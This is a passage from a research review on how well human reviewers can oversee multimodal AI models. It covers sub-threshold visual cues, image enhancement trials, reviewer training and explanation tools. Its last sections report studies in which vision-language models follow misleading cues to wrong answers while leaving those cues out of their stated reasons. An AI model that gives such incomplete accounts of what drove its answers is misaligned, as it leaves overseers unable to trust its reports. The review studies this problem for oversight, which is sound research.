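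Results from these specialised programs do not show that a general multimodal model uses the pulse. Many video models receive only some of the frames. If a model took one frame per second, a pulse of 72 beats per minute would look like a slow change that repeats 12 times a minute, and a pulse of exactly 60 would not show. Such a model could also miss a brief event that a reviewer saw clearly, if the event fell between the model's frames.

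Suppose a model rates how stressed people seem in recorded interviews, and it receives every frame. It could base its ratings partly on the pulse, which changes skin colour too slightly for people to notice, while the reviewer looks for a frown. Displaying a measured heart rate next to the video would show the reviewer the pulse as a number. Software can also magnify the colour change until people can see it.

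### Thermal pictures and the choice of colours

A thermal camera measures infrared light, which people cannot see. To show the result as a false-colour picture, someone has to choose a temperature range and assign colours to it. A poor choice can hide a difference that the camera measured.

Suppose one person's forehead is 0.3 °C warmer than another's. If a thermal image uses 256 shades to cover 20 to 40 °C, each step is about 0.08 °C and the foreheads differ by about four shades. If a hot engine in the background makes the software widen the range to −20 to 120 °C, each step is about 0.55 °C and both foreheads may get the same shade. A model that reads the stored temperatures would still receive the difference.

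Most public thermal datasets contain only false-colour pictures (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026, *ThermEval*), so models and people often see the same rendering. *ThermEval* tested 25 models and found that some depended on the choice of colours. LLaVA-1.5, an old model, told thermal pictures from ordinary ones 63–68% of the time in the original rendering, but recognised only 29–44% of thermal pictures after recolouring. Most of the recent models still performed well after recolouring.

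Gemini 3 Pro estimated the temperature at a marked point with an average error of 1.9 °C, compared with 2.7 °C for people. People did better at judging which of two people had the warmer forehead, nose or chest (84% correct against 74%). Some smaller models occasionally gave normal body temperature, 37 °C, regardless of the picture. A reviewer would probably accept that answer for a healthy person, and would notice the problem only when someone had a fever.

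### A difference that disappears from the picture

Satellites often record more bands than a screen can show. A sensor might record eight: blue, green, red, one at the edge of visible red, two in the near infrared and two in the shortwave infrared. Two fields might reflect the same share of light in seven of these bands but differ in the first shortwave band, where one reflects 20% and the other 28%.

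The fields look identical in an ordinary colour picture and in a common false-colour picture that displays near infrared as red, red as green, and green as blue. Only 21 of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight bands include the band that differs.

Blending all eight bands into three colours does not solve the problem. A simple blend multiplies the band values **x** by a grid of weights *W* with three rows and eight columns. A difference **d** between two fields disappears whenever

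$$W\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{0}$$

Showing eight bands in three color channels, each a weighted sum of the bands, gives three equations with eight unknowns, so at least five independent kinds of difference are lost whatever the weights. For example, if the red channel averages the two shortwave bands and the other channels leave them out, the image doesn't change when one of those bands rises by 8 points and the other falls by 8.

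A picture that shows only three of eight bands can also weaken a cue without removing it. If each band alone gives an ideal observer a d′ of 1, with independent noise, all eight together give a d′ of √8 (2.8), while three give √3 (1.7). In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the observer would be correct 98% of the time with eight bands and 89% with three.

### Models that take the extra bands

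Mallya, Gigi and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning*, gave Gemini 2.5 multispectral satellite data without retraining the model. They turned the bands into six pictures and explained each in the prompt. The pictures included ordinary and false-colour views and maps highlighting vegetation, water and moisture. On EuroSAT, a land-use recognition test, accuracy rose from 66.3% with the ordinary colour picture to 69.1% with all six.

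This approach suits oversight because the reviewer can look at the same six pictures and read the same explanations as the model. It also limits the model to what the pictures contain. The prompt lists three bands at the edge of visible red, but doesn't use them in any picture whose bands it specifies.

Other models take the bands directly. *Thermo-VL* (2026) extends a vision-language model to thermal infrared. Wolf, Rolih and Čehovin Zajc (2026), in *Towards True Multispectral Vision-Language Models for Earth Observation*, built LEO, which matches satellite images to written categories using ten bands, and compared it with two earlier models. These are average scores on seven datasets:

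| Model | Visible colours only | All bands |
|---|---|---|
| LEO | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama3-MS-CLIP | 35.1 | 35.5 |
| DOFA-CLIP | 43.3 | 33.9 |

A model can accept extra bands without using them well. Simple classifiers trained on DOFA-CLIP's image features did almost as well with all bands as with visible colours, so most of the model's drop in performance with the extra bands arose when it matched those features to text. Wolf and colleagues also point out that the captions in existing training data describe only what the visible colours show.

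LEO improved most on floods. In one scene, the floodwater did not stand out in visible light. LEO marked only the visible water when it had the three visible colours, but it marked the whole flooded area when it had all ten bands. A reviewer who saw only the ordinary colour picture would probably have judged the better, ten-band answer to be a mistake.

### What equipment can recover

Filtering can make a masked sound audible if the louder sound occupies different frequencies. Removing the 1,000 Hz tone in the earlier example would leave most of the 56 dB noise easy to hear. If both sounds occupy the same frequencies, a filter removes them together, so separating them requires, for example, a second microphone or a recording of the louder sound alone.

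To review signals outside human hearing and sight, people need them converted into sounds or images they can perceive. A bat's 40,000 Hz call becomes a 4,000 Hz sound if someone records it at a high enough sampling rate and plays it ten times slower. This keeps the detail, but an hour of recording takes ten hours to review. Shifting the pitch down in real time avoids the extra hours, but usually covers only a narrow range of frequencies at once. Satellite images involve a similar compromise, because a reviewer can see every band by looking through several images but then has to combine them from memory.

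A developer can test whether a translation preserves the cue by training a classifier on the reviewer's version alone. If the model distinguishes flooded fields from dry ones using all the bands, but a well-trained classifier cannot do so from the reviewer's picture, the picture has probably lost the cue and the reviewer needs a different one.

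## Trials of amplification and training for human reviewers

Perceptual augmentation can help a reviewer who misses a cue, either by making the cue clearer or by teaching the reviewer what it looks like. Researchers have tested both kinds of help mostly on doctors, dental students and people looking for fake photographs, not on people who check a multimodal model's answers. The trials are still relevant to employers of reviewers because they measure whether people find more without raising more false alarms.

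### Ways to strengthen a faint cue

Contrast stretching spreads a narrow range of grey levels over everything the screen can show. If *a* and *b* are the darkest and lightest levels of interest, a pixel with value *v* becomes

$$v' = 255 \times \frac{v-a}{b-a}$$

Stretching levels 100 to 125 across the full range of 0 to 255 makes every difference between them about ten times larger. Radiologists do the same when they choose a window on a CT scan, which recovers shades that the screen had merged. An ordinary 8-bit file has no merged shades to recover, so stretching only spaces out the levels it already contains.

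Frequency filtering strengthens some sizes of detail more than others. To apply an "unsharp mask", a common sharpening filter, software blurs a copy of the image, subtracts it from the original to isolate the fine detail, and adds *k* times that detail back:

$$I_{\text{sharp}} = I + k\,(I - I_{\text{blurred}})$$

The trial in *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* (Dogan and Biltekin, 2026), described below, used *k* = 1.5 and a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. These settings make the finest patterns 2.5 times as strong and a pattern with 10 pixels per cycle about 1.8 times as strong, but hardly change one with 40 pixels per cycle. Sharpening also leaves light and dark halos along strong edges.

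Zooming in helps with fine patterns, but for a gradual change in brightness across a whole picture, zooming out works better.

A difference image shows only what changed between two versions of a picture. Software subtracts one version from the other, multiplies the result and adds it to a medium grey. If one version is an altered copy of the other, their noise cancels, and multiplication can make even a one-level change in pixel value easy to see. Two separate photographs of the same scene each have their own noise, so their difference has about 1.4 times as much noise as either photograph.

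### How much gain helps

Suppose a tool multiplies everything in the image by a gain *g*. The signal has strength *s*, the noise in the file has standard deviation σₑ, and the viewer's own visual system adds noise σᵢ. Then

$$d' = \frac{g\,s}{\sqrt{g^2\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_i^2}}$$

With *s* = 4, σₑ = 1 and σᵢ = 10, the viewer starts out close to guessing:

| Gain | d′ | 2AFC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
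| 1 | 0.40 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.83 | 98% |
| 20 | 3.58 | 99% |
| No limit | 4 | 99.8% |

The gain multiplies the noise in the file along with the signal, so d′ can never exceed *s*/σₑ, which is 4 here. Amplification helps only because the viewer's own noise stays the same. At a gain of 10 the two noises are equal, and further gain improves d′ less and less. But some of a viewer's noise grows with the noise on the screen, which lowers the limit. If that part always equalled the amplified noise from the file, d′ could not exceed 2.8.

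Gain has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. At a gain of 10, the screen can show only a tenth of the file's brightness range at once, or about 26 of 256 levels. Clipping turns everything outside that range solid black or white, so a reviewer would need to view about ten different ranges to see the whole picture. Gain also amplifies irrelevant detail. If a jacket's weave varies by 2 levels in the file, it varies by 20 on the screen and may mask the cue beside it.

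### Signals spread over many pixels

More gain is no use to a viewer who fails to combine information from a large area. Suppose a faint signal brightens every pixel by δ, each pixel has independent noise σ, and the viewer combines only *n* of the pixels. If the viewer's other noise is negligible, then

$$d' = \frac{g\,\delta\sqrt{n}}{g\,\sigma} = \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

and the gain cancels out. In the earlier example of a square of 64 by 64 pixels, δ was 0.25 grey levels and σ was 4. A viewer who combined 41 of the 4,096 pixels would have a d′ of 0.4 at any gain.

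Averaging blocks of 8 by 8 pixels helps by reducing the noise from 4 levels to 0.5. A viewer who could still combine 41 samples would then reach a d′ of 3.2. The shift would still be only a quarter of a level, so the program has to apply some gain after averaging and before rounding.

In *Model‐based image restoration targeting higher‐dose digital mammography*, Brandão, Borges and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful kind of noise reduction on six breast radiologists. The radiologists looked at four mammogram patches and picked the one with a simulated cluster of calcium specks, which can be an early sign of cancer. To find each person's threshold, the software lowered the specks' contrast after three correct answers in a row and raised it after every mistake. The thresholds ranged from 5.1% to 6.2%.

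Each radiologist then judged 100 new cases at their own threshold, once with the original images and once after noise reduction. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 84.3%, equivalent to a rise in d′ from about 1.8 to 2.1. Processing cannot add information about the specks to a file, so the radiologists must have made better use of what was already there. With noise reduction, 91 answers changed from wrong to right and 55 from right to wrong. One patch in every case contained a cluster, so the trial could not show whether the processing would cause false alarms in healthy breasts.

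### Magnifying small changes in video

*Eulerian Video Magnification for Revealing Subtle Changes in the World* (Wu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that uses averaging and amplification to reveal changes in video that people cannot see. The program splits each frame into coarse and fine detail, then follows the value of each pixel over time. It keeps only changes at a chosen rate, such as 50 to 60 per minute for a resting pulse, multiplies them by a factor α and adds them back to the video.

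The same steps can magnify movement. If a pattern *f*(*x*) moves by a small distance δ, the brightness at each point changes by roughly δ times the slope of the pattern. Adding α times that change gives

$$f(x) + (1+\alpha)\,\delta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \approx f\big(x + (1+\alpha)\,\delta\big)$$

which looks like the same pattern after a movement 1 + α times as large. The approximation holds while (1 + α)δ is less than an eighth of the pattern's wavelength. A movement of 0.1 pixels in a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels can therefore become up to 20 times as large before the picture starts to distort.

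For the pulse in a face, Wu and colleagues used an α of 100 to 120. The pulse of 0.1 grey levels in the earlier example would then swing by about 10 levels above and below the average. But each pixel also had noise of 4 levels. A filter set to 50–60 beats per minute at 30 frames per second would pass about 0.4 levels of that noise, which the program would amplify to more than 40. Averaging 100 pixels first would reduce the amplified noise to about 4 levels. Wu and colleagues saw this effect when they added noise to a video of a face. The pulse stayed hidden with a small averaging filter but became clear with one four times as wide.

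They also checked that some of the magnified changes were real. The pulse they recovered from a newborn baby matched a hospital monitor. They attached a laser pointer to a camera whose vibration they had magnified, and the dot of light four metres away shook in time with the magnified video.

The user has to choose which rate of change to amplify, and this determines what becomes visible. In a video of a guitar, a filter for 72–92 cycles per second magnified the low E string, and one for 100–120 magnified the A string. A reviewer who chose the wrong range would see nothing unusual. The original method also amplifies noise and distorts fine detail, and Wadhwa, Rubinstein and colleagues developed a replacement to reduce these problems (*Phase-Based Video Motion Processing*, 2013).

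### Hits and false alarms in trials with readers

Hits alone cannot show whether an enhanced image makes people more sensitive or only lowers their criterion. The table gives average rates from three trials, with approximate d′ values calculated from them:

| Change to the image | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened dental X-rays | 52.5% → 78.2% | 16.8% → 9.8% | 1.0 → 2.1 |
| Chest X-rays with bones removed | 49% → 66% | 5% → 10% | 1.6 → 1.7 |
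| Magnified video of hands | 1% → 35% | 3% → 21% | about 0 → 0.4 |

The dental result comes from Dogan and Biltekin, who asked 20 final-year students to look for signs of disease around the roots of front teeth. A 3D scan of each patient provided the correct answers. The students judged the same 56 X-rays in three sessions at least a week apart, with the original, sharpened and blurred versions in random order. With sharpening, they found more of the disease and raised fewer false alarms, and the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Blurring lowered it to 0.66, presumably because it removed fine detail that the students needed. Any averaging of pixels therefore has to suit the size of the signal.

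Part of the increase in hits may reflect greater confidence, since Dogan and Biltekin counted "uncertain" as a negative answer. The students also could not zoom or adjust the contrast themselves, though reviewers normally can. Dogan and Biltekin warn that experienced radiologists might benefit less and could mistake the halos for disease.

*Bone suppression*, in which a program removes the ribs from a chest X-ray, had a more mixed effect. In *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs*, seven readers looked for a fungal lung infection. With the processed images, they found about 13 more cases each on average, but also marked about eight more healthy patients as infected. By the rates in the table, most of the change came from readers using a lower criterion for reporting an infection. The AUCs were somewhat more favourable, rising from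 0.80 to 0.85 for patients who could stand. Processing artefacts caused many of the false alarms. In one healthy patient, the program failed to remove the point where two ribs crossed, and all seven readers took the remaining shadow for an infection.

Williams, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing the unseen*, used Wu and colleagues' program to look for hidden tremor in Parkinson's disease. They filmed 26 patients' hands and 22 healthy people's hands, all without visible tremor, and magnified movements at 3 to 7 cycles per second by a factor of 20. Three neurologists judged the videos without knowing who was ill. Before magnification, they almost never reported a tremor. After magnification, they reported tremor in 27 of 78 judgements of patients' hands and 14 of 66 judgements of healthy hands.

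Healthy hands also tremble slightly, and the program magnified that tremor too. The neurologists could now see the movement but often could not tell whether it was a healthy tremor or a sign of Parkinson's. Training on magnified examples might have helped them. Some patients with Parkinson's never develop a tremor, so even a perfect magnifier would miss some cases.

A smaller study, *Using Eulerian video magnification to enhance detection of fasciculations* by Van Hillegondsberg, Carr and colleagues, examined muscle twitches in the nerve disease ALS. It reported a median of three twitches per body region in magnified video, compared with one when a clinician watched the patient directly. Part of that difference could come from reviewing a recording instead of watching live.

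Enhancement can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography*, five readers looked for air around the lung twice on ordinary X-rays, then a third time with a sharpened copy alongside. They answered "uncertain" far less often with the sharpened copy, but their accuracy, measured by AUC, changed little from the average of the first two readings. It changed by less than 0.02 for four readers and rose by about 0.03 for the least experienced. One reader's hit rate had already fallen from 93% to 83% between the two ordinary readings, so if the enhanced images always come last, researchers can mistake such drift for an effect of the enhancement.

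People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to which adjustments help. According to *Brightness and contrast adjustments influence proximal caries detection on handheld X-ray radiographs*, examiners in earlier studies tended to prefer darker images with more contrast, although these adjustments mostly made no significant difference to their diagnoses. In the paper's own trial, brighter images with less contrast made tooth decay harder to detect. Products can still reach dentists without such a test. *FDA-Approved AI Solutions in Dental Imaging* describes an image-enhancement tool from Overjet that nobody had evaluated for diagnostic accuracy.

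### Teaching ophthalmologists to recognise sex in a retina

Training reviewers suits cues that people can already see. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried such training with the signs of a patient's sex in retinal photographs. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, then used it to work out what people might look for.

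They mapped the areas that most affected the network's answers, and the maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc. They also used software to alter photographs so that the network became more confident that the eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. The team used these pictures to list the 14 possible differences mentioned earlier.

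The team used the network's pictures only as a source of ideas. They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, and nine differed between the sexes as predicted. They then measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five differed again: the total length of the vessels, the number of branches, the number of branching points, the area covered by vessels in one quarter of the retina, and the darkness of the ring around the optic disc. The estimated differences were also smaller in the second round. The difference in the number of branches, for example, fell from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27.

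The team then trained 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Participants first judged 100 pairs of photographs without feedback, choosing the male eye in each pair. They then received about 15 minutes of training, which included a short illustrated presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and judged another 100 pairs without feedback. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9% correct.

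| Observer | 2AFC accuracy or AUC | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 51.6% | 0.06 |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 65.9% | 0.58 |
| Non-experts after training | 66.2% | 0.59 |
| The study's network, hospital photographs | 0.728 | 0.86 |
| The study's network, public photographs | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| Best earlier network | 0.97 | 2.66 |

The observers did not all judge the same images, so small differences between the rows mean little. The people performed almost as well as the study's own network, which had learned from only about 3,300 photographs. The best earlier network had learned from about 1.8 million, and its d′ was more than four times that of the trained ophthalmologists.

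The ophthalmologists had failed at first because they did not know what to look for. They improved clearly after fifteen minutes of teaching, although nobody raised the contrast or enlarged the vessels for them. This part of the cue was therefore visible to them before the teaching, but they had not recognised it. The rest of the signal that the best network used could be either unrecognised or invisible.

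More practice with the same five features would probably not bring participants near a d′ of 2.66. If the features varied independently, an ideal observer using all the differences measured in the second round would reach a d′ of about 0.55. The features overlap, because a retina with more branches also has more branching points, so the true figure is probably lower. The participants already did at least that well, perhaps because the practice pairs taught them something the presentation had not mentioned.

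The ophthalmologists did no better than the non-experts, despite years of looking at retinas. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to take long experience. The hard part was finding a visible difference between the sexes. Once researchers had identified a simple one and explained it, beginners quickly performed as well as professionals.

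The trial had no group that repeated the test without training, so some of the improvement could have come from practice alone. It also tested people straight after the lesson, so it does not show how much they remembered later. The measurements confirmed that the five features differ between men and women, but not that the network relied on them, so a reviewer who learned all five could still be looking for features the model does not use.

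### Training people to spot generated faces

A larger and more recent trial did test people again months later. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, trained 524 people to recognise faces from five image generators. The researchers first inspected 500 generated faces and 500 real photographs and listed the visible flaws, such as malformed teeth or hair that merges with the skin. Some participants learned about flaws in general, and others learned about the flaws of one generator.

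Accuracy improved significantly for most generators, and training on one generator's flaws usually helped more than general training. Five months later, Guo and colleagues retested 342 of the participants and found no significant decline.

Specific training helps because different generators produce different flaws. More than half of the faces from StyleGAN3, a generator from 2021, had abnormal skin patterns, and malformed teeth were fairly common. None of the sampled GPT-5 faces had either flaw, so someone who learned to check skin patterns and teeth would look in the wrong places on a GPT-5 portrait. Training reviewers on a model's weaknesses may likewise go out of date when the developer replaces the model.

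StyleGAN3 often covers skin with tiny oval or diamond-shaped textures that are hard to see at normal size but obvious when enlarged. The researchers had found no earlier report of them. Reviewers will probably miss the textures unless they have been trained to look for them and can zoom in.

Advice alone may achieve little. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) tested whether telling people which imperfections to look for would help, and Guo and colleagues describe the gains as negligible. The more successful training programmes usually included examples or feedback.

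### When nobody knows the cue

In all of these trials, the researchers knew what they wanted people to find. Brandão and colleagues inserted the specks themselves, and Guo and colleagues knew which faces were generated. Someone who oversees a multimodal model often does not know what to look for, and so cannot tell which frequencies to amplify or which feature to train reviewers to recognize.

Each enhancement a reviewer tries adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer examines 20 enhanced versions of every image and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean images with each version. If the errors are independent, 64% of clean images will look suspicious in at least one version. To bring the total back to 5%, the reviewer must lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.26% per version. If only one version reveals a cue, with a d′ of 2, the reviewer would then detect the cue in that version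 21% of the time, compared with 64% if the reviewer had known which version to use.

People can learn from labelled examples even when nobody knows what the cue is. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which people got better at spotting generated faces after repeated feedback. Delavari and colleagues did not know what distinguished male from female retinas, but they knew the sex of every patient, so they could train a network, test its suggestions and give people feedback. To use their method on a multimodal model, a developer would need to suspect a particular trait or have a record of which answers turned out to be wrong.

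The candidates then need testing on new images before anyone teaches them to reviewers. Nine of the 14 candidates that Delavari and colleagues took from their network failed one of the two rounds of testing. If the team had taught all 14 straight away, the ophthalmologists would have spent most of their 15 minutes learning differences it could not confirm.

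## Trials of explanation tools and model assistants

A reviewer who does not know what cue to look for in an image can use an explanation tool, which estimates what influenced a model's answer, or ask a multimodal model for its reasons. In trials, the tools helped most when people already suspected the right cue, and models often did not mention cues that had changed their answers.

### Three kinds of explanation tool

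An attribution map marks the pixels that most affected a model's answer. The simplest kind measures how much the model's score for that answer changes when each pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages this measurement over many copies of the image with random noise added.

A concept test measures whether the answer depends on something the user has named, such as floppy ears. The user collects images with and without the concept, and a simple classifier learns to separate them using the model's features. The classifier's weights give a direction **v** in those features. The test then checks whether moving an image's features **h** in that direction would raise the score *f* for a class:

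$$\text{sensitivity} = \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} f(\mathbf{h})\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

Some explanation tools estimate how much a model's error on one image would change if it had trained without a given example, then rank the training examples by that estimate. If the top-ranked examples for an X-ray all have the same hospital tag in the corner, the model may be relying on the tag.

### Why a map can miss the point

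Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The score changes by *w*ᵢ for each unit of change in pixel *i*, so a simple map shows the size of each weight. A model that detects stripes one pixel wide has weights that alternate between +1 and −1. These weights all have size 1, so the map shows an evenly bright patch with no stripes.

The reviewer learns that the patch matters, but not why. If the stripes are below the detection threshold, looking more closely at the patch will not reveal them. In this simple model, the map is also the same whether or not the image contains stripes, because the weights do not depend on the image.

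The maps in the ophthalmologist training study likewise showed where to look in a retina, but not what differed there. When a cue covers the whole picture, as a slight change in overall brightness does, a map cannot even narrow down the location.

### Models trained to rely on the wrong thing

To test explanation tools properly, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such models by altering the training images. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each faulty training set, every image in one class had a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

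They then checked that the models relied on the cue. They took images that had no cue and that the model did not put in the affected class *j*, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class:

$$\text{reliance} = P(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the cue} \mid \text{answer is not } j \text{ without it})$$

Models that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty. Normal models scored below 0.1 for all three cues.

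For a faulty model, a perfect map would mark only the cue. Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with this ideal using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ranges below cover four ways of making the map:

| Images | Faulty model, tag | Faulty model, blur | Normal model, tag in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.46–0.61 |
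| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well and the blur poorly, but they also highlighted the tag when a normal model did not use it. For the dog photographs, the simplest maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound model.

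Concept tests detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but were less reliable at detecting blur. If the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or a finger joint, the faulty models looked much like the normal ones. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments was little help, because it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for stripes or blur. Rankings of training examples could reveal a cue only if the user started with an image that contained it.

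### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some knew which cues a faulty model might rely on, and the others did not. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

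| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, normal model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever tool they used. Each tool lowered their median rating of a faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Influential examples lowered the rating of normal models just as much, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell faulty models from normal ones.

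Informed participants rejected the faulty models only when they had concept tests. This may partly reflect caution, because the warning lowered the median rating by one point for both normal and faulty models. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether informed participants were also better at spotting the fault.

The blur that Adebayo and colleagues call "non-visible" is better described as an unrecognised cue than a sub-threshold one. People can see blur very well, as the earlier comparison of people and models showed, but they have little reason to suspect a blurred background because it is common in photographs. The study did not test cues too faint to see.

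Maps would probably be even less useful for sub-threshold cues, but concept tests could still work, because the user only has to sort images by whether they contain the cue and can sometimes do this without seeing it. For example, a developer who suspected that a model relied on camera traces could sort photographs by the camera recorded in each file's metadata.

### Evidence that users cannot read

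When the image did not contain the tag, three of the four kinds of map differed considerably between faulty and normal models, with similarity scores of 0.32–0.42. A user who saw only one map would not know whether it came from a faulty model. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) examined whether a computer could make that distinction.

The researchers used simple computer-drawn shapes and three cues: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 normal ones. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using explanations of 70 models from each, and tested it on explanations of the other 30 from each. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

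| Explanation | Flat shapes (dSprites) | 3D scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The maps of the 3D scenes contained evidence of the fault even for images that did not contain the cue and did not belong to the affected class. The classifier was right for 98–100% of these, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in the maps that a person could use. A reviewer can therefore miss both a cue in the image and the evidence of it in the explanation.

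This does not contradict the trial with people, because the classifier learned from 70 models that shared the fault it had to find, whereas a reviewer who does not know the fault has no such examples. Practice with labelled maps might let users pick up some of the same evidence, but Cardozo and colleagues did not test people.

### Can people tell what a feature represents?

After a tool isolates a feature that a model relies on, someone still has to work out what the feature represents. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested the ability of 377 people to do this for features from six image encoders. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that split an encoder's activity into thousands of separate features, and chose ones that mattered for recognising ordinary objects.

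Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, maps of where it was active in each, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in words, and a program scored how well each description matched the highlighted parts of the examples.

| Encoder | Locating (chance = 50) | Naming (chance = 0.19) | Confidence (1–5) |
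|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled photographs | 86 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

People did better than chance with every encoder. The naming scores ranged only from about 0.13 to 0.35, so small differences between them matter more than they seem to. ViT-B, a conventional classifier, was easier to interpret than the general-purpose encoders of the same size, including CLIP and SigLIP. Many multimodal models build on general-purpose encoders of this type.

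People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They felt surest about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least when describing them. DINOv2 was also the most human-like encoder in the contrast tests described earlier. An encoder can therefore respond to faint patterns much as people do and still have features that people struggle to understand.

Features that were active in a small area were easier to locate and name than diffuse ones. Across the six encoders, a small sample, the correlation between how concentrated the features were and the locating score was 0.91. People also pool diffuse cues poorly, so these cues could be hard to both perceive and explain.

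Colin and colleagues also found that an older kind of test made features look easier to interpret than they were. In that test, people chose which of two images would activate a feature. When the researchers replaced the helpful examples with nearly uninformative ones, people were still right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, probably because they could rule out the wrong image.

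### Registering, using and reporting a cue

A reviewer might hope to avoid these tools by asking the model what it relied on. Whether its answer is informative depends on three separate things. A model registers a cue if its features contain it, uses the cue if the answer would be different without it, and reports the cue if it mentions it. These can come apart in several ways:

| Registered | Used | Reported | What the reviewer gets |
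|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A wrong answer, although the model had the right information |
| Yes | Yes | No | Reasons that leave out what changed the answer |
| No | No | Yes | A description of something the model never received |

Models often fail to use information they have encoded. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two small, older models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether its features for the object's part of the image favoured the correct word over the alternatives. By their estimate, those features contained the correct information in 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Allowing for the probe's mistakes, the shares were at least 77.5% and 61%.

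A probe can pick up information that did not come from the image, and *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes can overstate a model's reliance on an image unless researchers also test them with the image removed. But Veikherman and colleagues also directed more of the models' attention to the object in question, which corrected errors about twice as often when the probe had found the right information as when it had not.

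Models also use cues that they do not report. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of coloured polygons with marks that pointed to a wrong answer. They analysed 50 pictures for which the model had answered correctly without the marks. With the marks, it gave the suggested wrong answer for 44 of them and did not mention the marks in 40 of those. For example, it called a purple polygon red and left the marks out of its explanation.

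When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model mentioned the cues more often but was less accurate. It gave the wrong answer for 49 of the 50 pictures, and mentioned the marks, the hint or both in 43 of those cases. However, 35 of the explanations mentioned only the hint. A reviewer who read them might remove the hint and think the problem was solved, although the marks alone had been enough to mislead the model.

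Asking the model to give its evidence and mention any cues did not reliably reduce errors. When asked to do this on 40 of the polygon pictures, the model mentioned a cue every time it followed one, but still gave 39 wrong answers. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose after this request in seven, fell in three and did not change in two.

Results varied in small tests of newer models. GPT-6 Luna gave the suggested wrong answer to 19 of 22 questions about the style or similarity of pictures, and never mentioned the cues. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. The tests differed too much to rank the models fairly.

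People could see all of these marks, so a careful reviewer could suspect them. With a sub-threshold cue, the reviewer would have only the explanation to rely on. Some models now include parts of the image in their reasoning, but these parts may not show what the models used either. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that altering the visual steps barely changed the models' answers, while altering the written steps changed them considerably.

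### Findings that models leave out

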